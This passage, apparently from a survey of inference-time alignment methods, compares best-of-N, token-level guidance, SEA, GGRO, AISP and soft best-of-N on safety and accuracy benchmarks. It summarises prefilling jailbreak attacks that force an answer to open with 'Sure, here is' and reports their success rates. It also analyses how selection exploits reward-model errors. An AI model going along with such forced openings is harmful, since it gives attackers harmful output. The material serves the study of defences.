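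Token-level guidance has no such ceiling. Raising the probability of each of 20 tokens by 50% makes the whole sequence about 3,300 times as likely, and the decoder generates only one answer. Token-level guidance could therefore work better when good answers are rare, provided that the scorer rates the right tokens highly.

Prefilling attacks, which force an answer to open with words of agreement such as "Sure, here is", put best-of-N in this position because every sample has to continue from the same opening. Yuan and colleagues found that best-of-N became less safe as the forced opening grew longer. On HEx-PHI in the table, which uses the same kind of attack, best-of-64 lowered the success rate from 54% to 34% on the larger model but hardly at all on the smaller one. ARGS did no better overall, so choosing each token did not solve the problem either.

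Other methods search over whole answers without relying on independent samples. Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA), by Yuan and colleagues, starts with an answer from the base model and represents it as logits at every position. It repeatedly shifts all the logits in the direction that raises the answer's log-probability plus w times its reward, adding random noise each time. It then converts the final logits into text. SEA can therefore revise the beginning of an answer in light of its end. It reduced the share of harmful answers from the smallest fine-tuned model to 5.6%.

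The GGRO paper reran SEA and found that it often produced incoherent text. Gemini scored SEA's dialogue answers at 7.34, below the unsteered model's 8.03. GGRO intervenes only where the base model is uncertain. It uses the gradient of the reward to pick a single token, lets the base model continue from there, and keeps the best of several continuations. GGRO cut the success rate of attacks on the larger model to 26% and raised the Gemini score to 8.75.

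AISP, a method from Kanai and colleagues, is closer to best-of-N. It generates 32 answers while adding random noise to the vectors from which the model computes its logits. A reward model scores the finished answers, and AISP moves the centre of the noise toward the values that gave high rewards. It does this for 32 rounds. When both methods used 1,024 samples in total, AISP achieved a higher average reward than best-of-N in all 12 settings. With GPT-4 as the judge, AISP won 46% of comparisons and lost 38% on SHP, but won only 39% and lost 37% on HH-RLHF, with the rest tied. Some of the limits of best-of-N can therefore be overcome with a reward model that scores only complete answers.

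### Over-optimization in both families

More samples also give best-of-N more chances to find an answer that the reward model overrates. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets the top score by mistake. Best-of-10 then returns such an answer about 1% of the time, and best-of-1000 about 63% of the time.

The GGRO paper shows this happening on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. As N rose from 2 to 48, the reward of the selected answers kept rising, but their accuracy peaked and then fell. Yuan and colleagues' results on AdvBench show a milder version, in which extra reward stops bringing extra safety:

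| Base model, fine-tuned | Reward, N = 32 | Reward, N = 64 | Harmful answers, N = 32 | Harmful answers, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −8.07 | −7.16 | 43.7% | 43.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.86 | −6.13 | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | −5.00 | −4.29 | 8.7% | 8.9% |

Whether more samples help depends on how well the reward model scores answers to the task. On GSM8K, going from 8 to 64 samples raised the reward by 3.0 points and accuracy from 42.5% to 57%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the reward rose by 2.6 points with the same model and reward model, but accuracy fell from 19.5% to 16%.

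The decline on MATH is only seven questions out of 200, so it could be chance. The unsteered model got 27.5% right, which makes best-of-N look even worse, but that comparison is doubtful because best-of-8 had a lower average reward than the unsteered answers. That should not happen when the same reward model selects the answers, so the unsteered answers probably came from different sampling settings.

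Kanai and colleagues provide another check, because in half of their tests they used one reward model to choose the answers and another to score them. When UltraRM did both, best-of-1024 averaged −2.65 across the six pairings of dataset and base model. When Eurus, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, chose the answers and UltraRM scored them, the average was −5.04. Much of the reward from such a large search therefore seems specific to the reward model that chose the answers. The two reward models may also rank answers differently, which would lower the second figure even without over-optimization.

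One remedy is to choose less greedily with soft best-of-N, which Aminian and colleagues analyse. The decoder draws one of the N answers at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward multiplied by a weight. A weight of zero gives ordinary sampling, and the method approaches best-of-N as the weight grows.

Suppose a reward model gives four answers scores of 3, 2.8, 2.5 and 1, and every score is correct except the first, which should be 1. Best-of-4 picks the first answer, whose true reward is 1. Soft best-of-4 with a weight of 2 picks that answer 49% of the time, and its true reward averages 1.86. If the first score had been correct, soft best-of-4 would have averaged 2.83, compared with 3 for best-of-4. Aminian and colleagues found that smoothing helped most when the reward model was poor, as this example suggests.

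ARGS usually fails differently, in that it often does not raise the reward of the finished answer at all. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it lowered the average reward from −2.36 to −4.96 on AdvBench and from 6.19 to −2.33 on MATH, even though each token had scored well when it was chosen.

A better scorer would remove this failure but could make over-optimization more of a problem. Best-of-N diverges from the base model by at most 3.2 nats for N = 64 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,024, which limits how much it can exploit errors in the reward. Under token-level guidance, a divergence of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 12.8 nats over 128 tokens, more than the 10 nats at which Mudgal and colleagues saw clear signs of over-optimization. On Mistral-7B, most of the gain from CARDS disappeared under a second reward model, which suggests that methods that score unfinished text can also over-optimize once they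 succeed in raising the reward.
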